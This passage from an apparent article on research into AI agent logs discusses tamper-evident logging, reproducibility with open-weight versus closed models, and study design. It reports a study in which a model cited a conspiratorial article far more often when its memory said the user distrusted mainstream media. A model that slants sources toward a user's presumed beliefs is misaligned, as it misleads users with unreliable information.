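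Vendors have mixed incentives to improve their logs. According to Kuan, they adopt logs that they can't secretly edit because "it closes deals" with customers who want to know what an agent did with their data. He has a stake in this, since he hopes to fund his work with a paid witness service, and he concedes that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out. But a vendor can prove that a log is unaltered without revealing the reasoning it has commercial grounds to hide, so logs may become harder to falsify before they become more complete.

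### Open-weight and closed models

A developer who runs an open-weight model also controls the server and can save the seed, the serving software version and the full reasoning trace. A checksum, a hash of the model's files, identifies which weights were running. Baltes and colleagues give an example in which another researcher with suitable hardware needs only the model's name and checksum to load the same weights with one command.

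Saving the hidden states would take a lot of space. A model with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers per layer, stored in two bytes each, would produce 600 kilobytes for every token, or 72 gigabytes for one request of 120,000 tokens. There is little need to save them, because a researcher with the weights and the exact text can recompute them later.

However, researchers who studied only open-weight models would miss a lot. The misrouted requests of 2025 came from a fault in one company's service, and the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning was in one company's harness, so no experiment on a private server could have revealed either. Most sessions in the public collections also come from Claude Code and Copilot, whose users mostly rely on closed models.

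Models can also respond very differently to the same input. Hagar gave six closed models the same questions about the US elections and the same search results, which always included an article containing a false or conspiratorial claim. Claude Opus 5.5 cited that article in 54 per cent of its answers when the agent's memory included a note that the user distrusted mainstream media, and in 24 per cent without the note. The three OpenAI models never cited it. Although this was not a coding task, the difference is a good reason not to assume that an open-weight model would react to a line in an instruction file as Claude does.

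Researchers can also study agents in which only the model or only the harness is open. Hagar ran closed models in an open harness, while Liu and Han ran an open-weight Qwen model in Claude Code. A setup like Liu and Han's would let a researcher record the model's hidden states while it worked under a commercial instruction stack.

Baltes and colleagues recommend testing an open model alongside the commercial one. They accept that a study of a closed product can be good science, but they consider its contribution weaker the less others can inspect. They are stricter about a study's own research tools, which researchers must disclose in full. Several studies of agent logs used closed models to label their data, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did with Claude Haiku 4.5, and would have difficulty meeting that standard. An open-weight model might have labelled the sessions less accurately, but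 other researchers could have repeated the labelling with the same weights, even though the sessions came from closed agents.
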